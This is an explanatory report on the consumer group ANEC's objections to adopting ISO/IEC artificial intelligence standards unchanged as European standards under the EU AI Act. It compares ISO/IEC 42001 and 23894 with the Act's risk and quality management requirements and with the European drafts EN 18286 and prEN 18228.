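# ANEC's position on adopting ISO/IEC artificial intelligence standards as European standards

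## How does an international AI standard become a European one, and what is ANEC's part in it?

The Brussels-based European Association for the Co-ordination of Consumer Representation in Standardisation (ANEC) represents consumers in the development of European standards, the technical documents that companies, testing bodies and public authorities use as common references. Since 2021, ANEC has objected to adopting international standards on artificial intelligence (AI) unchanged as European standards when they are meant to support EU law. The law in question is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that leaves much of its technical detail to standards.

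ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) write standards for the whole world. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, with CENELEC covering the electrotechnical field. The members of all four are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany or BSI in the United Kingdom. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries: the 27 EU states plus Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, North Macedonia, Serbia and Turkey.

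### ANEC's mandate and rights

ANEC dates from 1995. The expertise needed to represent consumers in national standards work was then fragmented or missing in many countries, according to ANEC's *Roadmap for the Standardisation Strategy* (2021), a response to a European Commission consultation. The EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) fund ANEC, and private foundations have paid for some of its AI projects.

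ANEC's formal standing comes from Regulation (EU) 1025/2012, the law that governs European standardisation. ANEC is one of four "Annex III organisations", European stakeholder bodies that receive EU support and participation rights under the regulation. The other three represent small businesses, workers and environmental interests. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* explains that the association may send a representative to any CEN or CENELEC committee or working group. Its experts can read the working documents, propose text, comment on drafts and give an opinion on whether a standard should be approved. ANEC also has a seat in the Societal Stakeholders Group, which sits under the Presidential Committee of CEN and CENELEC.

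ANEC has no vote. The national bodies take the final decisions, so any influence ANEC has must come earlier, through its experts' arguments in the drafting groups or through the national positions behind the votes. Its experts contributed from the beginning to the first European standard written for the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). In 2025 ANEC also set up an AI task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries. One aim, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), was to prepare them for the national "mirror committees", where each standards body settles its position on European drafts. (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation, another of the Annex III organisations.) An expert who persuades a mirror committee can affect how a country votes, while ANEC's own representative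 in the European committee can only try to influence that vote from outside the national delegation.

### The two committees

The international AI standards come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), the joint ISO and IEC committee for AI. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet.

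CEN and CENELEC set up their own joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. It is smaller, with 18 published documents and 35 in development on the same date. Its official scope, which iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* reproduces, includes two tasks that can conflict. JTC 21 is to consider adopting relevant international standards, including those from SC 42. It is also to produce documents that meet European market and societal needs and underpin EU legislation, principles and values. An SC 42 text might serve both purposes, but its drafters were not obliged to write it for the second.

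Both committees vote under the national delegation principle, by which each national body sends a delegation, forms a position and casts a vote. SC 42 has national bodies from around the world, while those in JTC 21 come from the 34 CEN and CENELEC countries. Many of the same people can be involved in both votes. Luxembourg, for instance, has a single national commission on AI, with 28 delegates, that follows both committees. European Commission officials also attend JTC 21 as "European Counsellors", who watch for gaps between the drafts and the AI Act but take no part in the drafting.

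### From an SC 42 text to a national standard

The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN and the Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC allow the international and European bodies to develop a standard in parallel, with one side leading. In May 2025, JTC 21 chose this arrangement for ISO/IEC 22440, on functional safety and AI, and let ISO lead. Alternatively, SC 42 publishes its standard first, and the European members then decide whether to adopt it, either unchanged or with European modifications.

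ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out a management system for organisations that develop or use AI, took the second route, and the national bodies' catalogues make it possible to follow the steps by date:

1. ISO and IEC published the standard in 2023. It had no European status at this point, and members of ISO and IEC were free to adopt it nationally or to leave it alone.
2. In May 2025, at a plenary meeting in Stavanger, Norway, JTC 21 agreed to hold a ballot on adopting the text directly.
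3. A European draft, prEN ISO/IEC 42001, went to public enquiry in late 2025. This is the stage at which anyone can comment through a national standards body. The Lithuanian entry for CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) has the enquiry running from 28 November 2025 to 25 January 2026, while DIN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) gave German readers until 12 February.
4. After the enquiry come its closure and then, in the sequence on the Lithuanian site, a formal vote by the national bodies.
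5. The result was EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, where EN stands for European standard. National editions followed. The Estonian one took effect on 1 April 2026, according to EVS (2026), the country's standards body; Ireland published its edition a day later, and DIN (2026) brought out a German translation in August.

The Estonian edition came out only about seven weeks after the German enquiry ended. That left very little time to rewrite the text, and nobody rewrote it. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) states that there are no technical differences from the 2023 text and that customers who bought the new edition by mistake can ask for a refund.

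A standard's catalogue number shows each stage of its adoption. In "EVS-EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026", ISO/IEC marks the international origin, EN the European adoption and EVS the Estonian one. Members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt every EN as a national standard, whereas ISO and IEC do not require their members to adopt international standards. If a European vote approves an international standard, all 34 countries must therefore adopt it, including any whose delegates opposed it.

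Adoption on this scale is common outside AI too. In 2021 ANEC said that 37% of CEN standards were identical to or based on ISO standards, and 70% of CENELEC standards were identical to or based on IEC standards. These figures cover all subjects and count unchanged and modified texts together.

### The SC 42 standards adopted so far

The proportion has been higher in AI. ETUC listed the 11 documents that JTC 21 had published by the time of its Stavanger meeting. Eight came from ISO and IEC. The three that JTC 21 had written itself were all technical reports, which are a lighter type of document, so every full European standard from the committee's first four years was an international text. The table also covers what has happened since.

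| International text | European status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | EN, 2023 | Concepts and terminology |
| ISO/IEC 23053:2022 | EN, 2023 | Framework for AI systems that use machine learning |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021 | Technical report, 2023 | Bias in AI systems and AI-aided decisions |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 | Technical report, 2023 | Robustness of neural networks |
| ISO/IEC 8183:2023 | EN, 2024 | Data life cycle |
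| ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | EN, 2024 | Guidance on risk management |
| ISO/IEC 25059:2023 | EN, 2024 | Quality model for AI systems |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024 | Technical specification, by May 2025 | Treatment of unwanted bias |
| ISO/IEC 5259, parts 1 to 4 | Positive vote by June 2025, for publication as ENs | Data quality |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | EN, 2026 | AI management system |
| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Public enquiry, August to October 2026 | Bodies that audit and certify AI management systems |

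The four data-quality parts have probably been published by now. Counting them and ISO/IEC 42001, there are 13 adoptions. Adding the five documents of JTC 21's own listed in the Luxembourg data sheet gives 18, the number the sheet reports as published. The most recent candidate for adoption is ISO/IEC 42006. The Lithuanian entry for CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026) gave 10 October 2026 as the closing date of its enquiry.

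### Why a European standard is not yet a harmonised one

A standard adopted as an EN has no legal effect under the AI Act unless it becomes a *harmonised standard*. The European Commission has to be involved at the start and end of that process, which its *General FAQ* describes.

The process begins with a standardisation request, a formal order in which the Commission sets out which legal requirements the standards should cover. For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 and updated it in June 2025. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. JTC 21 drafts the standards, and the national bodies vote on them. After a standard is published, the Commission checks its substance against the Act. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.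 An annex to the standard shows which clause covers which legal requirement.

Only this last step, the citation, brings the *presumption of conformity*. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, which the European Commission restated in the 2025 request, high-risk AI systems that conform to all or part of a cited standard are presumed to meet the essential requirements which that standard or those parts cover. High-risk systems are those the Act regulates most closely because of the harm they could do, and they include some tools for judging whether a consumer is creditworthy. If a company builds such a tool and follows a cited standard on risk management, an authority that doubts its compliance on that point has to show what is wrong. Without a cited standard, the company has to show that it complies. Use of harmonised standards remains voluntary, but ANEC expects the presumption to give companies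 a strong incentive to rely on them, which is a large part of why it cares who writes them.

EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024, the guidance on risk management, is formally a European standard, but a company that follows it in full gets no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, even though it might manage its risks better. SC 42 wrote the standard, CEN and CENELEC adopted it, and Estonia had it in force as a national standard from 1 March 2024, more than four months before the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal. But the Commission has not cited it, and JTC 21 is drafting a separate risk management standard, prEN 18228, to answer the Commission's request.

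Two other standards from 2026, both handled by Working Group 2 of JTC 21, illustrate the same point. EVS's catalogue lists "None" under directives or regulations for EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. The other standard, EN 18286:2026, is a European text on quality management systems for AI providers, which CEN and CENELEC approved in June 2026. It became the first harmonised standard for the AI Act on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). The Commission had asked for a new standard because, in its view, the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires.

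A standard that began as an international one can still be cited. The European Commission says European work should preferably rely on international standards, and turns to new standards where the international text does not fit the Act. A European standard can also refer to an international one, so material from SC 42 could end up in a cited standard that JTC 21 wrote. Whether a text is suitable for citation depends on whether it does what the law needs, and the adoption procedure does not include that check.

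Most of the standards for the AI Act are still unfinished. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one that August. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures, aiming for the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), these included asking JTC 21 to form a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, EN 18286 was then the only harmonised standard for the Act, and the rest were still in development. The missing standards were one reason EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety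 laws already regulate.

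## What does ANEC object to, and what does it ask for instead?

ANEC accepts that an international standard can become a European one, and even a harmonised one, if European bodies first review the text and change it where it falls short of EU law or values. It objects to copying a standard without that review, and to relying on standards that affect consumers but were made without their effective participation. ANEC has held this position since 2021, with some changes of emphasis. In its papers, ANEC discusses international standards in general and does not take a position on ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO/IEC 23894.

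### ANEC's conditions since 2021

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and ANEC commented on it that July. ANEC (2021) wanted the European standards to address fundamental rights and the EU's own values directly. Europe should "not just adopt" international texts, it wrote, because these could leave such values out. This wording does not rule out adopting some international standards. ANEC added that global markets and international trade should not get in the way of protecting European values, and that it cared about how committees make standards as well as what the standards contain.

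A month later, in its response on the standardisation strategy, ANEC suggested that each standardisation request should state whether CEN and CENELEC may offer the work to ISO or IEC, or must keep it in Europe to safeguard European values or ethics. The ad hoc groups that examine requests, which are open to all interested stakeholders, would assess each case and make a recommendation to the Committee on Standards, through which member states advise the Commission.

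In the same response, ANEC opposed using standards that could affect consumers if they were developed without effective consumer participation or failed to reflect European values. Read literally, this means a standard must meet both requirements. ANEC was writing about alliances with like-minded countries, which it feared might lead the EU to accept those countries' standards as proof of compliance with EU law. But its reason, that inclusiveness is intrinsic only to the European system, also applies to ISO and IEC.

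ANEC accepts adoption most explicitly in a footnote to *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’* (2024), its paper with BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's national consumer organisations. The two groups wanted the Commission to have the right to require in a standardisation request that drafting take place exclusively in Europe. In the footnote, they add that Europe could still adopt ISO and IEC standards after reviewing them and, if necessary, revising them to create a European version.

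The European safety standards for household appliances, the EN 60335 series, are based on an IEC series with the same number, but European experts could still change the text. ANEC has led work on revising the European standards, and says its contribution was essential in making them cover safe use by children, older people and people with disabilities.

ANEC and BEUC wanted the Commission to choose the route because CEN and CENELEC could hand the drafting of any requested standard to ISO or IEC, and often did. In 2023, 721 of CENELEC's 1,314 harmonised standards (55%) were identical to IEC publications, and another 194 (15%) drew on them. ISO had drafted just over a quarter of CEN's harmonised standards.

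EU lawmakers had already restricted who takes the final vote. Since July 2023, only national bodies from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) decide whether to adopt a European standard that answers a Commission request. ANEC's proposal concerns the earlier choice of which committee writes the text.

However, the Commission would exercise this power through its requests, so it could use it only for standards it had requested. ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 became European standards outside the request for the AI Act, so the power would probably not have stopped either adoption. Another recommendation in the 2024 paper would have applied to both. ANEC and BEUC asked that Annex III organisations be able to appeal against the adoption of any standard "originating elsewhere", whether or not the Commission had requested it.

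In July 2025, ANEC repeated that the Commission must have the right to direct where standardisation work takes place (ANEC, 2025). It cited the Commission's staff evaluation, which found that the way other countries, and therefore ISO and IEC, build consensus and include stakeholders is often not comparable with the European system.

The wording of ANEC's demand has varied since. CEN-CENELEC's 2026 summary, *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, says ANEC wants closer monitoring of international work and "clearer guidance" on when Europe may outsource standardisation. Guidance is weaker than a Commission right to direct, which would take some freedom away from CEN and CENELEC. In its own factsheet on the revision, ANEC stayed closer to its earlier demand, saying that the EU should decide when ISO/IEC work is appropriate for harmonised standards.

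### Can a standard reflect a right without defining it?

ANEC wants standards to reflect fundamental rights, but it also wants to bar standards bodies from defining those rights. In their 2024 paper, ANEC and BEUC list subjects that harmonised standards should not address, including the definition or legal interpretation of ethical values and of the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, matters of religion or ideology, and questions that belong to employers and trade unions. They also want the Commission and the European standards bodies to stop supporting international work on these subjects.

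In its 2025 paper, ANEC addresses the apparent conflict between the two demands by citing DIN 820-1, in which the German standards body sets out its own principles. The demands seem to conflict because it is hard to write a rule that protects a right without some view of what the right means. Under DIN 820-1, which gives AI as an example, standards must not define ethical values and may only deal with their technical implementation. Elected lawmakers would decide what fairness requires, leaving engineers to work out how to check for it.

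*The role of standards and standardisation processes*, a paper ANEC wrote with European Digital Rights (EDRi) and the European Disability Forum, proposed limiting standards to technical performance, documentation and processes. Bias is a good test of whether this limit works. Article 10 of the Commission's original proposal required companies to examine their data "in view of possible biases" without defining bias. The three groups cited this provision as a place where a standard risked interpreting fundamental rights.

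The final Act refers more narrowly to biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. But it still does not define bias or set a threshold. SC 42 has published a specification on treating "unwanted bias", a term that raises the question of who decides which biases are unwanted.

Suppose a bank uses an AI tool to recommend which loan applicants to approve. Two groups of 1,000 people apply, and 800 people in the first group and 600 in the second would repay. A tool that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. This tool has a bias of 20 percentage points if bias means a difference in approval rates, but none if bias means treating creditworthy people differently depending on their group, because it approves everyone who would repay.

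A standard can explain how to calculate both figures and require the bank's supplier to calculate them on suitable data and record the results. That is technical work, and SC 42 could probably do it as well as JTC 21. But if the standard says which of the two figures counts, or that a gap of less than ten points is acceptable, the committee writing it is deciding how much unequal treatment a consumer has to put up with. ANEC wants lawmakers to make that decision.

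So the two demands are compatible only if lawmakers make the decision. If neither the law nor the standard defines bias, the company that builds the tool chooses the definition. It could pick the measure on which its product looks best and still follow the standard. If the Commission had cited that standard, the company would also benefit from the presumption of conformity. Consumers could therefore be worse off with a standard that leaves out political choices than with one that sets a debatable limit.

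ANEC's other proposals go some way towards dealing with this:

- Legislation that relies on harmonised standards would have to define its requirements precisely. The current Regulation says this only in its introductory recitals, and ANEC and BEUC want to make it binding.
- A permanent body within the Commission, with experts in fundamental rights and consumer issues as well as technology, would check draft harmonised standards. One of its tasks would be to make sure that they do not define rights.
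- Organisations that use AI systems would have to assess the effect on fundamental rights themselves, because many harms depend on where and how they use the system. This comes from the joint paper with EDRi and the European Disability Forum. The final Act requires such an assessment from some users, including lenders that evaluate consumers' creditworthiness.

The first of these came too late for the AI Act, which is already law and leaves the term open. Whoever writes the standard on data and bias will have to interpret it to some extent, so the check before citation matters more than it would under a more precise law. ANEC and BEUC doubt that the present check is good enough. Outside consultants assess draft harmonised standards for the Commission. Between 2016 and 2020, fewer than 28% of their assessments were positive, and the rest failed mainly because the drafts did not match EU law.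 That figure covers all sectors and does not separate international texts from European ones, so it is little help in judging whether ISO and IEC drafts do worse.

The example also weakens the link between the values argument and the objection to international standards. ANEC's rule would forbid a ten-point limit whether JTC 21 or SC 42 wrote it, and would allow a neutral method for measuring bias from either committee. The values argument is therefore a strong reason to want clear laws but a weaker one to prefer a European committee. That preference still has some basis, because technical choices such as which groups to compare can affect people's rights even when nobody sets a limit. JTC 21 makes those choices with reference to the AI Act and with Commission officials present, whereas SC 42 has no duty to follow the Act.

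### The case for one global standard

The main argument against ANEC's position is that shared standards make trade easier. If a company can follow the same standard in Europe, Japan and Brazil, it can design and test its product once. If each market has its own, the company has to repeat some of that work, which small companies may struggle to afford. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade therefore favours international standards over regional or national ones. ANEC and BEUC acknowledge that the agreements that let CEN and CENELEC share work with ISO and IEC follow the same idea.

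However, the trade agreement allows countries to depart from an international standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, which can include consumer protection. ANEC's European version would fit within that exception if the review showed a real gap between the standard and the law, but it would be much harder to defend if it were based on a general suspicion of foreign texts.

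The saving also depends on whether the international standard meets the requirements of EU law. If it does not, a company that sells in Europe still has to meet further requirements, so adopting the international text saves it only part of the work.

The other argument is that if Europeans lead the drafting in ISO and IEC, European ideas can spread to countries that would never adopt a standard made in Brussels. ANEC recognised in 2021 that both industry and the Commission wanted this "first-mover advantage". The Commission still does. In October 2026 it argued that jurisdictions which invest in standard-setting are more likely to see their standards adopted globally, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Its executive vice-president, Stéphane Séjourné, said that Europe must keep setting the rules "rather than simply follow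 standards designed elsewhere". ANEC could quote that sentence to support its own position.

ANEC replied in 2021 that the influence may not materialise. ISO and IEC do not oblige their members to adopt the resulting standards, and some members, including the United States, do not follow the European model of a single standard for each subject. Europe could therefore make concessions to get an international text, adopt it in all 34 CEN and CENELEC countries and then find that its main trading partners had not adopted it.

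ANEC also doubted that Europe would always lead, because the United States, Japan and increasingly China had the expertise to lead work in areas of strategic interest to the EU, even against European opposition. It also saw a risk to Europe's strength in ISO and IEC, which rests partly on its number of separate votes. If the two organisations gave special treatment to European bodies and groups such as ANEC, other members might renew their calls to give the EU one vote as a bloc instead of 27.

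These are good reasons not to count on influence, but the point about adoption is not enough to make ANEC's case. Countries outside Europe have even less reason to adopt a European standard than an international one. A standard can also spread without national adoption, because customers ask for it in contracts or companies seek certification under it. ANEC argues more convincingly that a European standard that meets the needs of both business and society can give European companies an advantage abroad. That is possible, but ANEC's papers give no example from AI.

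International AI standards also matter to consumers outside Europe. ISO/COPOLCO, ISO's consumer policy committee, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the centrepiece of international work on AI and says it aims to address risks even where regulation is behind. In a country with no equivalent of the AI Act, a voluntary international standard may be the most protection consumers can get. ANEC represents European consumers, who have the Act and could lose protection if the same standard replaced a stricter European one. Both positions are reasonable, and an international standard could serve consumers elsewhere without becoming a route to compliance with EU law.

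### The revision of Regulation 1025/2012

ANEC has changed its position on whether to revise Regulation 1025/2012, the EU law on standardisation. In August 2021 it did not think the regulation needed a revision. It wanted better implementation, especially by member states, which it thought had done too little to help weaker stakeholders take part in national standards work. By January 2024 ANEC and BEUC were asking for amendments and a new name, the "Standardisation Governance Act".

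ANEC and BEUC used the AI Act as their main example of why the Regulation had to change. They argued that the negotiations had shown how unclear the line was between what lawmakers should decide and what they could leave to standards bodies. They also relied on the 2016 *James Elliott* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. But ANEC had cited the same judgment in 2021 as a reason to apply the existing Regulation properly, so the judgment alone cannot explain its later call for change. Timing probably played a part, since the 2024 paper was a contribution to the Commission's evaluation of the Regulation. ANEC has never asked for a completely new law, and in July 2025 it still preferred amendments over a full revision.

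The Commission's proposal of 6 October 2026, COM(2026) 780, would repeal and replace the Regulation, according to 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch government note to parliament. EUbusiness reports that the proposal would strengthen EU coordination in international standardisation to promote European interests while respecting WTO principles. The Commission also plans a Centre of Excellence to help organise its standardisation activities, including international ones, according to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis by a Greek organisation for open technologies.

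Coordination is much less than ANEC asked for. It could help European delegations take a common position in SC 42, but it would not decide whether a requested standard may go to SC 42. The measures EUbusiness lists do not include a right for the Commission to make that decision.

The proposal is closer to ANEC's demands on some other points. It would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure that civil society can participate effectively. It would also require standards bodies to publish a list of the stakeholders who took part in developing each standard, which would make it easier to see whether any consumer representative was involved.

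The proposal would also guarantee free access to standards developed under EU law, following recent court rulings. ANEC has long wanted harmonised standards to be accessible, but free access could make it harder to adopt international ones. Standards bodies earn part of their income from sales, so ISO and IEC may be less willing to let their standards become harmonised if they must then be free to read. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an analysis for the open-technology group OpenForum Europe, lists access to harmonised standards, and its effect on the use of international standards in EU regulation, among the problems with the current system.

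ANEC may find it harder to accept that the proposal would let the Commission send standardisation requests to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI (the European telecommunications standards body), and make more use of external technical specifications under certain conditions. Many important software standards come from these other organisations, and ΕΕΛΛΑΚ expects the change to speed up standardisation work.

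In 2021 ANEC complained that outside specifications were often developed without transparency and without helping consumers to take part. In 2025 it said that any alternative process must respect democratic legitimacy, legal scrutiny and public-interest representation. The duty to publish lists of participants would apply to the new organisations too, but a published list does not give consumer groups the money or expertise to take part. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, so ANEC has time to ask for stronger conditions.

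## Could ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 meet the AI Act's requirements?

Neither standard could meet the Act's requirements on its own. ISO/IEC 42001 covers part of what the Act requires of a company's quality management but omits some legal duties. ISO/IEC 23894 offers only advice, so a company cannot use it to show that it has met a requirement. These assessments come from the European Commission, its research service (the Joint Research Centre) and a standards body. ANEC has not assessed either standard.

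### How the two standards work

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its work on AI. Management adopts an AI policy and sets objectives. Staff then assess the risks, as well as the effects the organisation's AI systems could have on individuals and society, and choose controls. An annex offers 38 controls on matters such as data quality and information for users. The organisation may leave a control out but must justify this in writing. It must also audit its management system and correct any failings.

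An outside auditor can certify that an organisation's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate does not show that any particular AI system is accurate or fair.

ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on managing AI risks. Any organisation can adapt it to its own situation and should use it alongside ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management, according to the OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894)* (2026). It has the same structure as ISO 31000, with additions specific to AI, according to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024). The organisation decides which risks it will accept, identifies and analyses the risks it faces, chooses how to treat them, and then keeps watching for changes.

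*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement in a standard and "should" marks a recommendation. ISO/IEC 23894 makes recommendations, so it contains no requirements that an auditor could certify against or an authority could enforce.

### What Articles 9 and 17 ask for

Both articles apply to *providers*, the companies that put a high-risk AI system on the market or into service under their own name. Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify, estimate and evaluate the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must remove or reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible. It must add safeguards for the risks that remain, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. It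 must also test the system before release, using metrics and thresholds chosen in advance.

Article 17 requires a documented quality management system that keeps the provider in compliance with the whole Act. It must include a regulatory compliance strategy, procedures for design, testing and data, monitoring after sale, reporting of serious incidents and communication with authorities. According to the European Commission's webinar slides *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), "quality" in EU product law refers to the level of safety and other public goals that the law sets. Businesses ordinarily use the word to mean something closer to customer satisfaction.

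| | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 23894 | AI Act, Articles 9 and 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a risk? | An effect of uncertainty, good or bad | An effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad | The probability of harm combined with its severity |
| Whose risk counts? | Mainly the organisation's, though it must also assess effects on people | Mainly the organisation's, with advice to consider effects on people | That of people whose health, safety or rights the AI system could harm |
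| What does it cover? | The organisation's management system | The organisation's risk management | Each high-risk AI system, and the provider's procedures for keeping it compliant |
| Can anyone check the result? | Yes, but an auditor checks the management system | No, because it sets no requirements | Yes, through documents and tests of the AI system |

ISO has long used both definitions of risk, one for managing organisations and the other for making products safe. The European Commission points out that the Act's definition matches the one in ISO Guide 51, which covers safety. SC 42 chose the organisational definition for these two standards. An international committee could write a standard that fits Article 9, but it would have to start from product safety.

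### A credit-scoring system that rejects the wrong people

Suppose a lender builds its own system to score loan applicants. Among applicants who would repay, the system rejects 50 in every 1,000 with a long credit history in the country, but 200 in every 1,000 who recently moved there. The lender would have earned €300 on each loan, so the 150 additional rejections cost it €45,000, while better data on newcomers would cost €100,000.

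If the lender looks only at its own objectives, it can reasonably decide to leave the system unchanged. It might even consider the system a success if the reduction in bad loans makes up for the lost business.

A careful lender that used the two standards would probably look further. ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to assess effects on individuals, and ISO/IEC 23894 recommends considering them separately from effects on the business. Fair treatment may also be one of the lender's objectives, and a fine for discrimination is a risk to the lender itself. Either standard could therefore lead it to find and fix the problem.

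But ISO/IEC 42001 does not set how much weight the lender must give the rejected applicants. If the lender has documented its assessment and justified its controls, an auditor could certify its management system even though the 150 people still have no loan. The threat of a fine does little to deter the lender if it thinks nobody will notice.

Under Article 9, the lender starts with the risk to applicants. A newcomer who would repay has a 20% chance of being wrongly rejected, compared with 5% for someone with a long local history. The severity of the harm depends on what the loan was for and whether the person can borrow elsewhere. The lender cannot offset that harm against its savings on bad loans. It has to try to reduce the risk through the system's design, for example by using data that better predicts whether newcomers will repay. It could then add human review of the remaining rejections.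 If the lender had set a maximum gap of five percentage points before testing, the system would fail because the gap between the two groups is 15 points.

However, the lender set the five-point limit itself. The Act requires a threshold suited to the system's purpose but gives no number, so a lender could choose 20 points and pass its own test. An authority could challenge that choice as inappropriate, which it could not do under a purely voluntary guide. Even so, Article 9 gives applicants less certainty than its emphasis on testing might suggest.

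Article 17 still applies once the system is in use. The Act counts a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, so the lender might have to report discriminatory rejections to the authorities. According to BSI's item-by-item comparison (2026), ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent duty.

### What the Joint Research Centre concluded

The Joint Research Centre's view became more critical once it examined the two standards specifically. In May 2023, before the Act was final, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues found in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* that the international standards under consideration already covered some of the requirements, and they expected planned European standards to fill many of the gaps.

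At the May 2024 webinar, Josep Soler Garrido of the Joint Research Centre listed the main areas in which ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act:

- their objectives and terms, including the definition of risk
- their focus on organisations, with little attention to products
- their reliance on guidance, with few requirements
- gaps in their technical coverage of what the Act requires

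The complaint about guidance applies much more to ISO/IEC 23894 than to ISO/IEC 42001, which contains requirements. The other complaints apply to both, although ISO/IEC 42001 is a little less inward-looking than the list implies because it requires organisations to assess effects on individuals.

A few months later, the Joint Research Centre's policy brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explained that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity. This rules out ISO/IEC 23894 in its present form. The brief also found ISO/IEC 42001 "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act, but suggested that a new European standard could refer to some of its clauses.

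The Joint Research Centre thought that SC 42's work on transparency could be a solid foundation for a European standard, and that some existing controls in the ISO/IEC 27000 series would apply to cybersecurity. It also warned that a standard with too many requirements would be counterproductive, especially if they were abstract or open-ended.

According to the brief, the views in it are its authors' own. But the Joint Research Centre is part of the Commission, which decides whether to cite a standard, so the centre's assessment is a better guide to what the Commission will accept than to how well the standards work in practice. The assessment compared the text of the standards with the law, so it cannot show whether lenders certified to ISO/IEC 42001 treat applicants any better or worse than other lenders do.

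BSI's comparison is more specific about Article 17. BSI found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on a compliance strategy, reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. On data management, the standard offers controls that a company can choose not to use. On monitoring after sale, it has the organisation evaluate its own performance. BSI sells standards, so it benefits from presenting the European standard as an addition to ISO/IEC 42001 and "not a replacement", but the gaps it listed do concern duties under the Act.

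### What JTC 21 wrote instead

By September 2024, JTC 21 had declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC. It gave the specific European context as its reason, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). It had also started its own standard on quality management, which became EN 18286.

EN 18286 is mainly meant to help organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector, meet Article 17. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, and the Commission cited it in October. The lender in the example could therefore use EN 18286 to gain a presumption of conformity for the quality management duties it covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not give the lender that presumption.

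ANEC seems to view EN 18286 favourably. A short item about ANEC's work in CEN-CENELEC's July newsletter described the standard as bringing consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". ANEC's experts had argued for clear requirements that strengthen consumer protection and accountability, but the item did not list which of their proposals the committee accepted. It also did not compare EN 18286 with ISO/IEC 42001. It is therefore weak evidence that EN 18286 protects consumers better than ISO/IEC 42001, and it gives no indication of what ANEC thinks of the international standard.

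The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft and went to public enquiry in May 2026. The text in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, as the Act does, and its scope excludes "managing risk faced by organizations". It also has a chapter on testing and another on controlling risks in a set order of priority. JTC 21's draft therefore differs from ISO/IEC 23894 on the points that the Joint Research Centre criticised.

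But prEN 18228 would not settle the lender's problem with thresholds. Providers would have to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, and the standard would not specify an acceptable level. The lender would still choose between five points and 20, though it would have to write down its criteria and follow a process for setting them. JTC 21's separate draft on bias may leave companies similar freedom. In late 2025, ETUC described that draft as including bias that the system's provider and user do not want, "according to their specification of the AI system".

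The draft makes little formal use of SC 42's work. The only standard it lists as essential to applying its requirements is another European draft, on logging, transparency and human oversight. ISO 31000, on which ISO/IEC 23894 relies, appears in an annex that is only for information. The Joint Research Centre suggested that EN 18286 refer to the useful clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 where appropriate. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can probably keep much of its system and add the missing legal duties.

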